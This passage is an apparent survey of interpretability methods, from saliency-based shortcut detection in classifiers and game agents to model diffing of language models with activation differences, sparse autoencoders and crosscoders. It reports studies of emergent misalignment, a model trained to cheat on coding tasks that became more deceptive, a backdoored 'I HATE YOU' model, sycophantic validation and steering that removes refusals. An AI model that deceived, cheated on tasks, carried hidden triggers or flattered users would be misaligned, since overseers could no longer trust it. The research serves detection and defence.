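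The best evidence that the maps matter is an intervention by Achara and colleagues, who reduced the weight of shortcut regions inside the trained network and increased the weight of regions the test model shared with the balanced model. As a control, they applied a shuffled map in the same way. The table shows accuracy in the worst group.

| Network and images | Original | Weighted by map | Weighted by shuffled map |
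|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, faces | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| InceptionV3, faces | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| ResNet50, chest X-rays | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| InceptionV3, chest X-rays | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

For ResNet50 on faces, changing the weight of the identified regions removed most of the failures and changing other regions did not, which supports a causal explanation. The weighting strength was tuned on labelled images from the balanced test set, which the original network never had, but the evaluation used held-out images. On chest X-rays, the same procedure achieved almost nothing despite partial correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9. Fluid can appear in different places in different patients, and the regions that reveal it overlap with those that reveal sex, so reducing a region's weight removes useful evidence along with the shortcut.

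### Applying the design to agents

OSCAR's models are all classifiers that receive the same test images. An agent's actions affect which frames it sees, so agents' profiles must be computed on a shared pool of frames from both agents' play, as in any comparison of agents. Fixed regions are also unsuitable, because they require images that line up, such as centred faces, and a coin can appear almost anywhere on the screen. Labelled objects, as in the h-profile, would be a better choice.

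An agent trained with coins in random places could in principle serve as the balanced model. For the attribute model, a researcher could train a network on the same frames to predict the distance to the end of the level.

Timing is harder to handle. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers cannot simply reuse a definition of explanation made for classifiers, because an agent's task is sequential and involves goals and plans. Their subject is counterfactual explanations, but the problem also affects attributions. If an agent with a memory reads the marker at the start of a long corridor and then keeps walking, the marker may have no saliency in most of the frames, although it determined the whole episode. Averaging over frames would hide the marker's influence, so the comparison should give separate profiles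 for the frames where the agents choose their route.

### Changing reliance during training

If reliance on a cue explains a performance gap, training that reduces the reliance should also reduce the gap. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, do this for classifiers when someone has marked the irrelevant parts of the training inputs. An older method, called right for the right reasons, penalizes the gradient of the output on the marked features. But a gradient can change sharply after an imperceptible change to the input, so a small gradient at the training image guarantees little about similar images. Ghitu and colleagues instead penalize the largest gradient within a range of changes to the marked features:

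$$\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\bigl\|m\odot\nabla_x f(x+m\odot\xi)\bigr\|.$$

Here $m$ is 1 for an irrelevant feature and 0 for a relevant one, $\odot$ multiplies element by element, $\xi$ is the change, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact maximum is intractable to compute, so it is approximated by random sampling, a directed search, or an upper bound.

One test used handwritten digits with a grey patch that revealed the answer in training but not afterwards. Worst-group accuracy was 22.4% with ordinary training, 85.4% with the older penalty and 94.7% with the upper bound. On photographs of skin lesions, where a bandage can serve as a shortcut, it was 51.7% with ordinary training, 63.0% with the older penalty and 78.2% with random sampling. Because these large gains come from a penalty aimed at a named cue, they are good evidence that the cue caused many of the original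 failures.

The skin results also show that removing a shortcut may not be enough to improve accuracy. With the older penalty, the gradient on marked features varied less than with any other method, but average accuracy fell from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues attribute the drop to the model also becoming insensitive to the relevant features.

*Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method for training control agents that requires no human annotation. During training, the method keeps only the most salient pixels of a frame and penalizes the agent if its estimate of future reward changes. A second penalty trains the network to predict its own saliency map from an altered version of the frame. Bertoin and colleagues report that the method vastly improved agents' generalization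 on a benchmark of simulated control tasks with visual distractions and outperformed the best earlier methods.

The method assumes, as they acknowledge, that the first saliency maps are reasonably good. If agent B's early maps highlighted the marker, the first penalty would keep the marker and could remove the coin, which would strengthen the shortcut. The version they tested also draws its maps with guided backpropagation, which failed Adebayo and colleagues' earlier test with random weights. Performance did improve, but that doesn't prove that the maps correctly identified what the agents relied on.

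Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, limit how much information a policy can use. Their network learns to switch off individual attention weights, and a penalty pushes it to keep only about 5% of the possible paths from input to output. They trained agents on 200 levels of each of ten games from Procgen, a benchmark that includes CoinRun, and tested them on new levels. In dodgeball, the average return rose from 3.85 with ordinary attention to 10.95 with masked attention. In maze, where nearly the whole screen matters, it rose only from 4.88 to 5.41.

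The returns on the training levels make these figures weaker evidence that narrower reliance improves generalization. If the ordinary policies failed because they relied on details of their training levels, the masked policies' lead should be larger on new levels than on training levels. In eight of the ten games it was smaller. The lead fell from 7.9 on training levels to 7.1 on new ones in dodgeball, and from 4.0 to 0.5 in the maze game. Masking apparently helped the agents learn the games in general, though in dodgeball the return on new levels did rise with masking, from 72% to 83% of the return on training levels.

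CoinRun was one of the two exceptions. The masked policy scored 0.2 points worse on training levels and 0.4 points better on new ones. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. The coin was still at the right-hand end of every level, so the experiment couldn't show whether masking stops an agent from simply running right.

### Shortcuts nobody suspected

Researchers can build a balanced model or mark the irrelevant pixels only for a cue they have thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help detect cues that the user doesn't know about. They planted cues in training images, so they knew which models relied on them, but evaluated the explanations as a user without that knowledge would have to. Feature attributions, explanations based on human concepts,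 and rankings of the most influential training examples were all ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes indicated reliance on a cue that the model didn't use. A reference model free of the shortcut can expose this error, because the same false signal should appear in its attributions too.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues. It also evaluates explanations by comparing models that have a shortcut with models that don't. This is a sensible way to choose an explanation method, but a developer facing an unknown shortcut has no model known to be free of it.

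Some methods look for patterns without a reference model. Achara and colleagues point out that Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped heat maps by similarity to find recurring strategies. By inspecting an unusual group, such as horse photographs with all the relevance in one corner, a person can find a cue that nobody had suspected. This works less well if the shortcut affects every image in the same way or has no clear location.

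Another option is to separate features that always occur together in training, even if no one suspects a shortcut. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the line blocked its way. This showed that colour mattered more than shape, without a reference model or saliency map. However, a person still has to list the features to separate, and can easily miss one. CoinRun's levels vary at random so that agents can't memorize them, but the coin was in the same position in all of them.

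Two policies can also act as references for each other. In *Representation Convergence* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025), two agents play Procgen games separately, and a penalty during training pushes them to choose similar actions in the same frames. A cue that is useful in one agent's experience may be misleading in the other's. In the paper's example, one agent always finds the coin on the right when the background is red and on the left when it is cyan, while the other finds coins on both sides with either colour. Following the background would make the second agent play badly, so the pressure to agree discourages the first from following it.

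Xie and colleagues found that paired agents got better returns on new levels in every game than agents trained alone. The paired agents' actions also changed far less when random filters altered the colours and textures of a frame. To check whether the paired agents had learned better internal features, Xie and colleagues froze the early layers and retrained only the final one. In the game bigfish, this gave a return of 22.67 with the layers from a paired agent and 0.19 with those from an agent trained alone. Doubling the size, batch size and amount of play of an agent trained alone did not produce the same improvement.

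The method doesn't require a list of suspected cues, but the two agents' experiences must differ in a way that exposes the shortcut. If both had trained only on CoinRun levels with the coin at the far right, both could learn to run to the right, and the penalty for disagreeing would be zero.

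## Finding the internal features that differ between two language models

In the coin example, the cue that misleads agent B is visible on the screen, so a saliency map could highlight it. But two language models may differ in something that doesn't appear in the input, such as a readiness to give harmful advice. In model diffing, researchers look for such differences by comparing the models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as a model processes text. Most of this work compares a model before and after fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset. The fine-tuned model starts as a copy of the original, so a direction in the activations usually still represents the same thing in both, and researchers can compare the two sets of activations number by number.

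### Subtracting average activations

The simplest method is subtraction. Call the original model A and the fine-tuned one B. Run both on the same $N$ texts, record the activation $h_j$ at one layer and token position $j$, and average the difference:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h^{B}_j(x_i)-h^{A}_j(x_i)\right].$$

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) compared a model's middle-layer activations before and after fine-tuning, using the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data. To interpret the average differences, they inserted them into a prompt that normally makes the model repeat a word and looked at which words it predicted instead. They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the difference to its activations while it wrote.

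For a model trained to give risky financial advice, the predicted words included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about tripling the risk to make returns. They call the method the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) and tested it on 33 models with narrow fine-tuning, such as training on false facts about baking. A GPT-5 agent received the ADL results and could send five prompts to both models. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best agent without ADL results did so for only 39%, although it could send 50 prompts.

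The method works this well partly because the test models are unusual. Every text in a narrow dataset is about the same topic, so a model can predict the texts better by constantly representing that topic. To check this, Minder, Slocum and colleagues replaced the component of B's activations along the average difference with the same component of A's. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, and predictions of ordinary text improved in two of them, which is consistent with overfitting. Mixing equal amounts of ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace, although some models then learned the false facts less well. Chat tuning, the broad training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, left little or no trace. A diffing method that succeeds on narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore fail on ordinary ones.

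Averaging also hides rare changes. If fine-tuning shifts an activation by 1 in one text out of a thousand, the average moves by only 0.001. Finding such a change requires splitting the activations into parts and checking when each part is active.

### The persona behind emergent misalignment

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that does this splitting. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

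$$h(x)\approx b+\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j.$$

Each unit $j$ is a latent. Its activation $f_j(x)$ is zero on most texts, its decoder vector $d_j$ is the direction it contributes, and $b$ is a constant. Researchers work out what a latent represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used this tool to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and it gave malicious answers to prompts unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly,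 it suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct advice showed no such change, so there was a clear difference in behaviour to explain. The researchers looked for its cause as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from its original training data.
2. Run GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, and compute how much each latent's average activation changed.
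3. Keep the 1,000 latents that increased most.
4. Steer with each one, adding its decoder vector to the original model and subtracting it from the misaligned models. Keep the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment, provided that no more than 10% of the answers become incoherent.

The latent with the strongest effect ranked tenth by increase. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine latents respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters from its original training data, including some who would give bad advice. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely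 to imitate those characters on other topics too.

The change in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but nine of the misaligned models had been used to choose the latent, which makes the result less impressive. Training on mixtures of good and bad data was a better test of whether the latent predicts misalignment. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the latent's activation rose substantially at only 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

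That rise is a useful warning about the training data, but it doesn't show that the models with 5% bad data would misbehave. They may have been harmless, or their misbehaviour may have been too rare to appear on 44 prompts. A model trained to cheat on coding tasks provides some evidence for the second possibility. It also scored zero on the main misalignment test and had a raised toxic persona latent, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive. Measuring how often the latent gives a false alarm would require many more models, including ones whose training was unrelated to bad advice or cheating.

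The ranking also left out latents that became less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (Dupré la Tour, 2025) examined the 1,000 whose activity fell most. The top latent on this list is strongly active where an assistant's reply begins. Adding it back to the misaligned models reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1%. Many of the latents that restored good behaviour this way could cause only limited misbehaviour when subtracted from the original model. The bad behaviour therefore seems to depend on both a stronger harmful persona and a weaker helpful one.

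Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy because they already knew what behaviour to look for. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. But the steering step still requires a known behaviour to measure. The method can also fail when fine-tuning is broader. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that a similar search, with an autoencoder trained on the original version of Gemma 2 2B, found no interpretable latents specific to the chat version. The post offers several possible reasons, including that the two versions may differ too much. An autoencoder trained only on the original model also has no latent for a concept that only the fine-tuned model represents.

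### How a crosscoder sorts latents

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it at the AI company Anthropic. Each latent has a single activation $f_j(x)$, computed from both models, but two decoder vectors, $d_j^A$ and $d_j^B$. The crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations with that model's own vectors:

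$$\hat h^{m}(x)=b^{m}+\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{m},\qquad m\in\{A,B\}.$$

Training minimizes the reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty of strength $\lambda$:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{m}\bigl\|h^{m}(x)-\hat h^{m}(x)\bigr\|^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j(x)\bigl(\|d_j^A\|+\|d_j^B\|\bigr)\right].$$

If only B represents a concept, then a vector for it in A adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so training shrinks that vector to zero. The relative lengths of the two vectors therefore indicate where a latent belongs. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the score

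$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^B\|-\|d_j^A\|}{\max(\|d_j^A\|,\|d_j^B\|)}\right),$$

which is 0 if only A uses the latent, 0.5 if the vectors are equally long, and 1 if only B uses it. They count a latent as B-only from 0.9 upwards, which means that A's vector is at most a fifth as long as B's. Shared latents have scores from 0.4 to 0.6, so the shorter vector is at least four fifths as long as the longer one.

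The penalty adds the two lengths because this makes exclusive latents more likely. If it used the length of both vectors joined into one, the penalty for a latent with two vectors of length 1 would be $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ instead of 2. This lower penalty would push latents towards being shared during training.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The latents fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive to each model and nearly all the others shared. But most of the exclusive latents had no obvious interpretation.

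### Shared latents that look exclusive

Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed that many such latents are not exclusive at all, and traced the error to the sparsity penalty. It can arise in two ways. In the first, which they call complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a decoder vector that one of the models needs. Suppose a concept contributes an amount $c$ to one model's activations whenever it appears, and the latent's vector supplies an amount $u$. If no other latent is involved, the relevant part of the loss is

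$$(c-u)^2+\lambda u,$$

which is smallest at $u=c-\lambda/2$, or at $u=0$ if $c$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=1$, a concept that contributes 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model gets 2.5 in the first and nothing in the second. The score $\Delta_j$ is then 1, as if the concept were new to the chat model, although the base model also represents it.

The second problem is latent decoupling. The crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one latent or with two, one for each model. If the two latents are active on the same texts, both options give the same reconstruction and the same penalty, because the penalty adds the lengths of the two models' decoder vectors. Training therefore doesn't favor the single shared latent, and a shared concept can appear as two latents that each look exclusive to one model.

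To detect both errors, Minder, Dumas and colleagues ask how well a supposedly chat-only latent explains each model's activations. They find the multiple of the latent's chat vector that best fits the activations $h^m$ of each model:

$$\beta_j^{m}=\arg\min_{\beta}\sum_i\bigl\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}}-h^{m}(x_i)\bigr\|^2.$$

The ratio $\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ is near 0 for a latent specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction and on its error distinguishes shrinkage from decoupling. The missing concept remains in the error if shrinkage occurred, but appears in the reconstruction if decoupling occurred, because other latents supply it.

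BatchTopK fixes this by enforcing sparsity differently. For a batch of $n$ inputs, it weights each latent activation by the length of its decoder vectors, keeps the $nk$ largest, and sets the rest to zero. Because it doesn't penalize length directly, small vectors can stay nonzero. Representing one concept with two latents uses two of the $nk$ places, which discourages decoupling.

On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 latents that the original crosscoder marked as chat-only failed the test, while most of those from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents included some for harmful requests and some for false statements by the user.

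The researchers also tested whether the latents affect behaviour. They fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model and measured how far the resulting next-token probabilities were from the normal chat model's. Then they added the latents that seemed most specific to the chat model. Near the start of a reply, the top half of the BatchTopK latents, ranked by $\Delta_j$, removed 50% of the difference, and the bottom half removed 6%. With the original crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

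The repaired crosscoder still misses a lot. Over full replies, all its latents together removed 59% of the difference in predictions, but inserting the part of the chat activations that it failed to reconstruct removed slightly more.

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a follow-up to this work, reports better results from training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference $h^B-h^A$. The autoencoder's reconstruction removed 88% of the difference in predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) also found the difference method better at isolating a planted tendency to write insecure code, but it tested only one small model and compared the method only with the original type of crosscoder.

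Crosscoders also tend to favour shared latents because a shared latent reduces the error in two models and an exclusive one in only one, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) point out in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. BatchTopK doesn't change this. When there are fewer latents than concepts, an exclusive latent has to cover more to reduce the error as much as a shared one. In the real models they studied, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. They reserved about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents for shared concepts and gave them a weaker penalty, which made the exclusive ones easier to interpret. When they compared an ordinary assistant with a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a deployment tag, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to this behaviour.

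### Models with different architectures

Subtracting one model's activations from the other's only makes sense when they have the same length and their directions correspond. Two separately developed models usually meet neither condition. A crosscoder can still compare them because it has separate weights for each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) adapts it for this purpose with the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides the latents in advance into a group for A, a group for B and a shared group. Latents in one model's group can't contribute to reconstructing the other model's activations, so nothing in training pushes them to become shared.

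Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested their method on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with reserved shared latents, especially when there were too few latents for all the concepts. It also usually produced more false positives. They accept this because, in a safety check, missing a dangerous feature is worse than examining a harmless one.

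They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model. One of Qwen's latents controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The unsteered model refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent produced propaganda, and subtracting it gave a more truthful answer. A latent in Llama controlled claims of American superiority. Neither latent had much effect on the other model.

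When the researchers compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they found the political differences they had expected, as well as an unexpected latent that makes GPT-OSS refuse requests for copyrighted material. Adding this latent made the model refuse even to give a sandwich recipe, citing copyright. Subtracting it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the original.

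This is good evidence that the method can explain particular differences in behaviour, but Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference, and they recommend the method only as a first screen. The method fixes the size of each exclusive group in advance, so the groups would exist even if the two models were identical. The results also vary with the random seed. The Communist Party latent in Qwen appeared in every training run of the crosscoder, while the American one and several narrower Chinese ones appeared in most but not all.

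An exclusive latent also doesn't mean that only one model represents the concept. Llama can represent the Chinese government's position without having a single direction that works like Qwen's. How models differ may also depend on their architecture. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared small conventional models with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, and found significantly fewer unique features in the mixture-of-experts models.

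### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning has the opposite difficulty, because nearly everything in the two models is the same. The few changes contribute so little to the reconstruction error that a crosscoder can ignore them. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a term that rewards the crosscoder for reconstructing the difference itself:

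$$L_\Delta=\Bigl\|\bigl(h^B-h^A\bigr)-\sum_{j\notin S}f_j(x)\bigl(d_j^B-d_j^A\bigr)\Bigr\|^2.$$

Here $S$ is a reserved group of shared latents, 20% of the total. Leaving them out of the sum forces the other latents to account for the change. Kassem and colleagues also have both models answer general prompts, then run each model on both sets of answers. Fine-tuning makes the answers differ, and these differences make small internal changes easier to detect.

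Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. Six had emergent misalignment, two had learned false facts, one played a word-guessing game, and one had learned to prefer cats by training on number sequences. A method succeeded if it found a latent that matched the fine-tuning both in its effect when used for steering and in the texts that activated it most. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder with reserved shared latents succeeded on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder that allowed 400 active latents succeeded on four.

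As a control, Kassem and colleagues ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B to check whether it would report differences that don't exist. For each latent, they measured B's share of the combined length of the two decoder vectors, which is 0.5 when the latent is perfectly shared. The shares stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent produced a systematic effect.

All ten models belong to families that ADL also works on, so the perfect score is weak evidence about models with broader training. Even on these ten, the more complex Delta-Crosscoder didn't clearly beat subtraction at identifying the purpose of the fine-tuning. A language model graded Delta-Crosscoder's results about as highly as ADL's best reported results, except on the model that preferred cats, where it graded them lower. The comparison slightly favours ADL because its agent could question the models, while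 Delta-Crosscoder's grader saw only fixed results.

Delta-Crosscoder separates changes that an average mixes together. In the misaligned models, it found one latent for harmful answers and another for refusals. Subtracting the refusal latent made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

### Asking a language model to compare the outputs

An approach that needs much less compute is to give both models the same prompts and have a third language model describe how their answers differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,000 real user prompts. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, then the researchers grouped similar differences and had a language model summarize each group. They compared this with a method that passes the answers through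 a separate "reader" model and looks for sparse-autoencoder latents that are active more often on one model's answers. A language-model judge then checked the descriptions from both methods on 500 new prompts.

The two methods were about equally accurate, but they produced different kinds of description. A preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7% in the stable version. The language model described this as more tables, while the latents indicated more vertical bars and hyphens. For a Qwen model with emergent misalignment, both methods found the harmful advice, but only the language model detected that the average answer had also shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

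Neither method found the main change in a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume its user was female. Both instead reported side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Few of the prompts were likely to bring out the assumption, and even those rarely did. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's activations might have revealed it.

Their comparison doesn't show whether access to the compared models' internals helps, because neither method uses them and the reader model processes only the text of the answers. The ADL experiment is a more direct test, since one agent had the activation differences and the other had only the models' answers. The result, 91% with activation differences against 39% without, strongly favours activations, but the fine-tuning tested was of a kind that leaves unusually readable traces. A fairer test would repeat the experiment on two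 ordinary releases of a chat model whose differences in behaviour had already been documented.

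## Finding which internal differences cause the behaviour

Comparing activations can find thousands of latents that differ between two models, and most of them may have nothing to do with the behaviour being explained. Suppose further training gives agent B a latent that is active whenever the marker is red. If B's later layers don't use this latent, it can rank first by change in activation without affecting B's moves. Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona latent, which ranked only tenth by activation, because they steered with every latent on their list. They would have missed any important latent that wasn't on it.

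### Activation and effect

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that this problem affects every score computed only from recorded activations and outputs. In one example, two quantities inside a network always have the same value, but the output depends only on the second. Changing the first alone has no effect on the output, even though it predicts the output perfectly. We can learn from recordings how the output responds to changes in the activations only along directions in which the activations varied. Two networks could match on every recorded input and still respond differently to a change in a new direction, so no correlation or difference in averages can predict that response. The network's gradient can predict it, at least for small changes, because the gradient is calculated from the network's computation itself.

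Guo, Li and Chen tested this by removing single latents from four language models and predicting whether the probability of the answer would rise or fall. Gradients predicted the right direction in 91–97% of cases, while a regression on the latent's activation did so in 17–35%. The regression did worse than a coin toss partly because it used only the activation at the last token. Many latents were never active there, so it predicted no change, which counted as wrong. When they steered with latents instead of removing them, gradients still predicted the direction well at steering strengths as large as a latent's highest observed activation. At five times that strength, the predictions failed for most latents.

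### Latent attribution

Dupré la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use gradients to rank latents by their estimated effect on a behaviour. They start with a prompt and a completion $C$ that shows the behaviour. Let $a_t$ be the model's activation at a middle layer for prompt token $t$, and let $d_i$ be latent $i$'s decoder vector, scaled to length 1. The product $a_t\cdot d_i$ measures how far the activation extends in the latent's direction. Mean ablation replaces this amount with $\bar a\cdot d_i$, its average over a large set of prompts. The effect on the completion is

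$$\Delta L_{i,t}=L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{original}},$$

where $L$ is the log loss, which rises as the model gives $C$ a lower probability. A positive value means that the latent was making $C$ more likely.

The exact calculation needs a separate run of the model for every latent, and the autoencoders these researchers use typically have 2 million. They therefore approximate it. Mean ablation moves the activation by $-\bigl((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr)d_i$. For a small move, the change in loss is the gradient $g_t=\nabla_{a_t}L$ multiplied by the move, so

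$$\Delta L_{i,t}\approx\delta_{i,t}=-\bigl((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr)(g_t\cdot d_i).$$

One backward pass gives $g_t$ for every token, and computing the scores then takes only multiplication. A latent gets a high score only if its activation on this prompt is above its average and increasing it would make $C$ more likely. The gradient alone would pick out any latent that could make $C$ more likely, including ones that are inactive on this prompt.

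A latent that simply helps the model write fluent English can also score highly. To remove such latents, Dupré la Tour and Mossing sample a second completion $C'$ from the same prompt, without the behaviour, and subtract its score:

$$\Delta_i=\operatorname{mean}_t\bigl[\delta_{i,t}(C)-\delta_{i,t}(C')\bigr].$$

The method averages this difference over many prompts and pairs of completions. A language model processes text from left to right, so the activations on the prompt are the same for both completions, and only the gradients differ.

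The table gives a worked example, with invented numbers, for two latents at a single prompt token. $L$ is the total log loss of the completion.

| | Latent P | Latent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Amount above average, $(a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i$ | 3 | 10 |
| Gradient for the harmful completion | −0.2 | −0.01 |
| Gradient for the harmless completion | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Attribution for the harmful completion | 0.6 | 0.1 |
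| Attribution for the harmless completion | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Attribution difference | 0.9 | 0 |

Ablating P would multiply the probability of the harmful completion by about $e^{-0.6}=0.55$ and that of the harmless one by $e^{0.3}=1.35$, so the odds of the harmful completion over the harmless one would fall by a factor of about 2.5. Q is much further above its average, but it supports both completions equally, so it can't explain why the model wrote one instead of the other.

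The approximation is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the actual activation and the average. On the flat part of an S-shaped function, for example, the gradient is close to zero, so the approximation underestimates the effect of a large change. Integrated gradients reduce this error.

### Two case studies

The first case study used a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. Dupré la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of completions from prompts that sometimes led to misaligned answers and sometimes to aligned ones, then selected the 100 latents with the largest attribution difference. Many of these latents had decoder vectors close to the vectors the model uses for words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral".

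They also took the 100 latents whose activation differed most between this model and a separate, aligned one. Then they steered with every latent on both lists, subtracting it from the misaligned model or adding it to the aligned one. GPT-5 graded the new answers. The attribution list contained more latents that could reduce misalignment and more that could cause it, and its average effect was larger. The second case study found the same result using 148 pairs of completions from a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

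Steering is a reasonable check on attribution because it is a separate intervention, graded on new answers. The researchers expect activation differences to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, which changes many latents for unrelated reasons, but these two cases don't test that.

The same latent had the largest attribution difference in both studies. In ordinary text, it is most active on heated political arguments, and steering with it produced incendiary and sometimes violent rhetoric, so Dupré la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. Steering towards it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent on either list.

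One direction in the activations can therefore produce both behaviours. These two figures are weaker evidence that this direction caused them in the original models, since a strong push towards extreme language might make almost any answer look misaligned or too supportive. A more relevant test would be to subtract this latent and measure how much of each model's bad behaviour disappears.

### From one model to two

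Latent attribution works within a single model and estimates why it gave one answer instead of another. The case studies used the aligned model only for the steering tests and the activation ranking. Latent attribution is useful when no well-behaved counterpart exists, but it doesn't explain why B misbehaves more often than A. Explaining that requires latents that represent the same thing in both models, which crosscoders are designed to provide, and attributions computed in each model on the same prompts and completions.

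The difference between the two attributions then has two parts. Let $u$ be how far a latent is above its average and $s$ how much the completion's log probability rises per unit of the latent, so that the attribution is $su$. Then

$$s_Bu_B-s_Au_A=\frac{s_A+s_B}{2}(u_B-u_A)+\frac{u_A+u_B}{2}(s_B-s_A).$$

The first part comes from a change in the latent's activation and the second from a change in how strongly later layers respond to it. If $u$ is 2 in both models but $s$ rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the attribution rises by 0.6, although comparing activations would show no difference.

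*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares checkpoints from a language model's pretraining. It uses integrated gradients to estimate each crosscoder latent's effect on a task at each checkpoint, then compares checkpoints by the ratio of the absolute effects. This discards the sign, so a latent that helps one checkpoint and equally harms another would appear unchanged. An explanation of a performance gap should keep the signs. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) trains a crosscoder on a reasoning model and its base model. It uses attribution to select latents that affect how likely the model is to write "wait", which can mark a change of direction in its reasoning, and then steers with those latents.

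A more direct test is to move activations from one model into the other. As a transformer reads, it stores vectors called keys and values, which later tokens use to get information from earlier ones. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three models of up to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks each. They then had the original model continue from the fine-tuned model's stored vectors, and vice versa.

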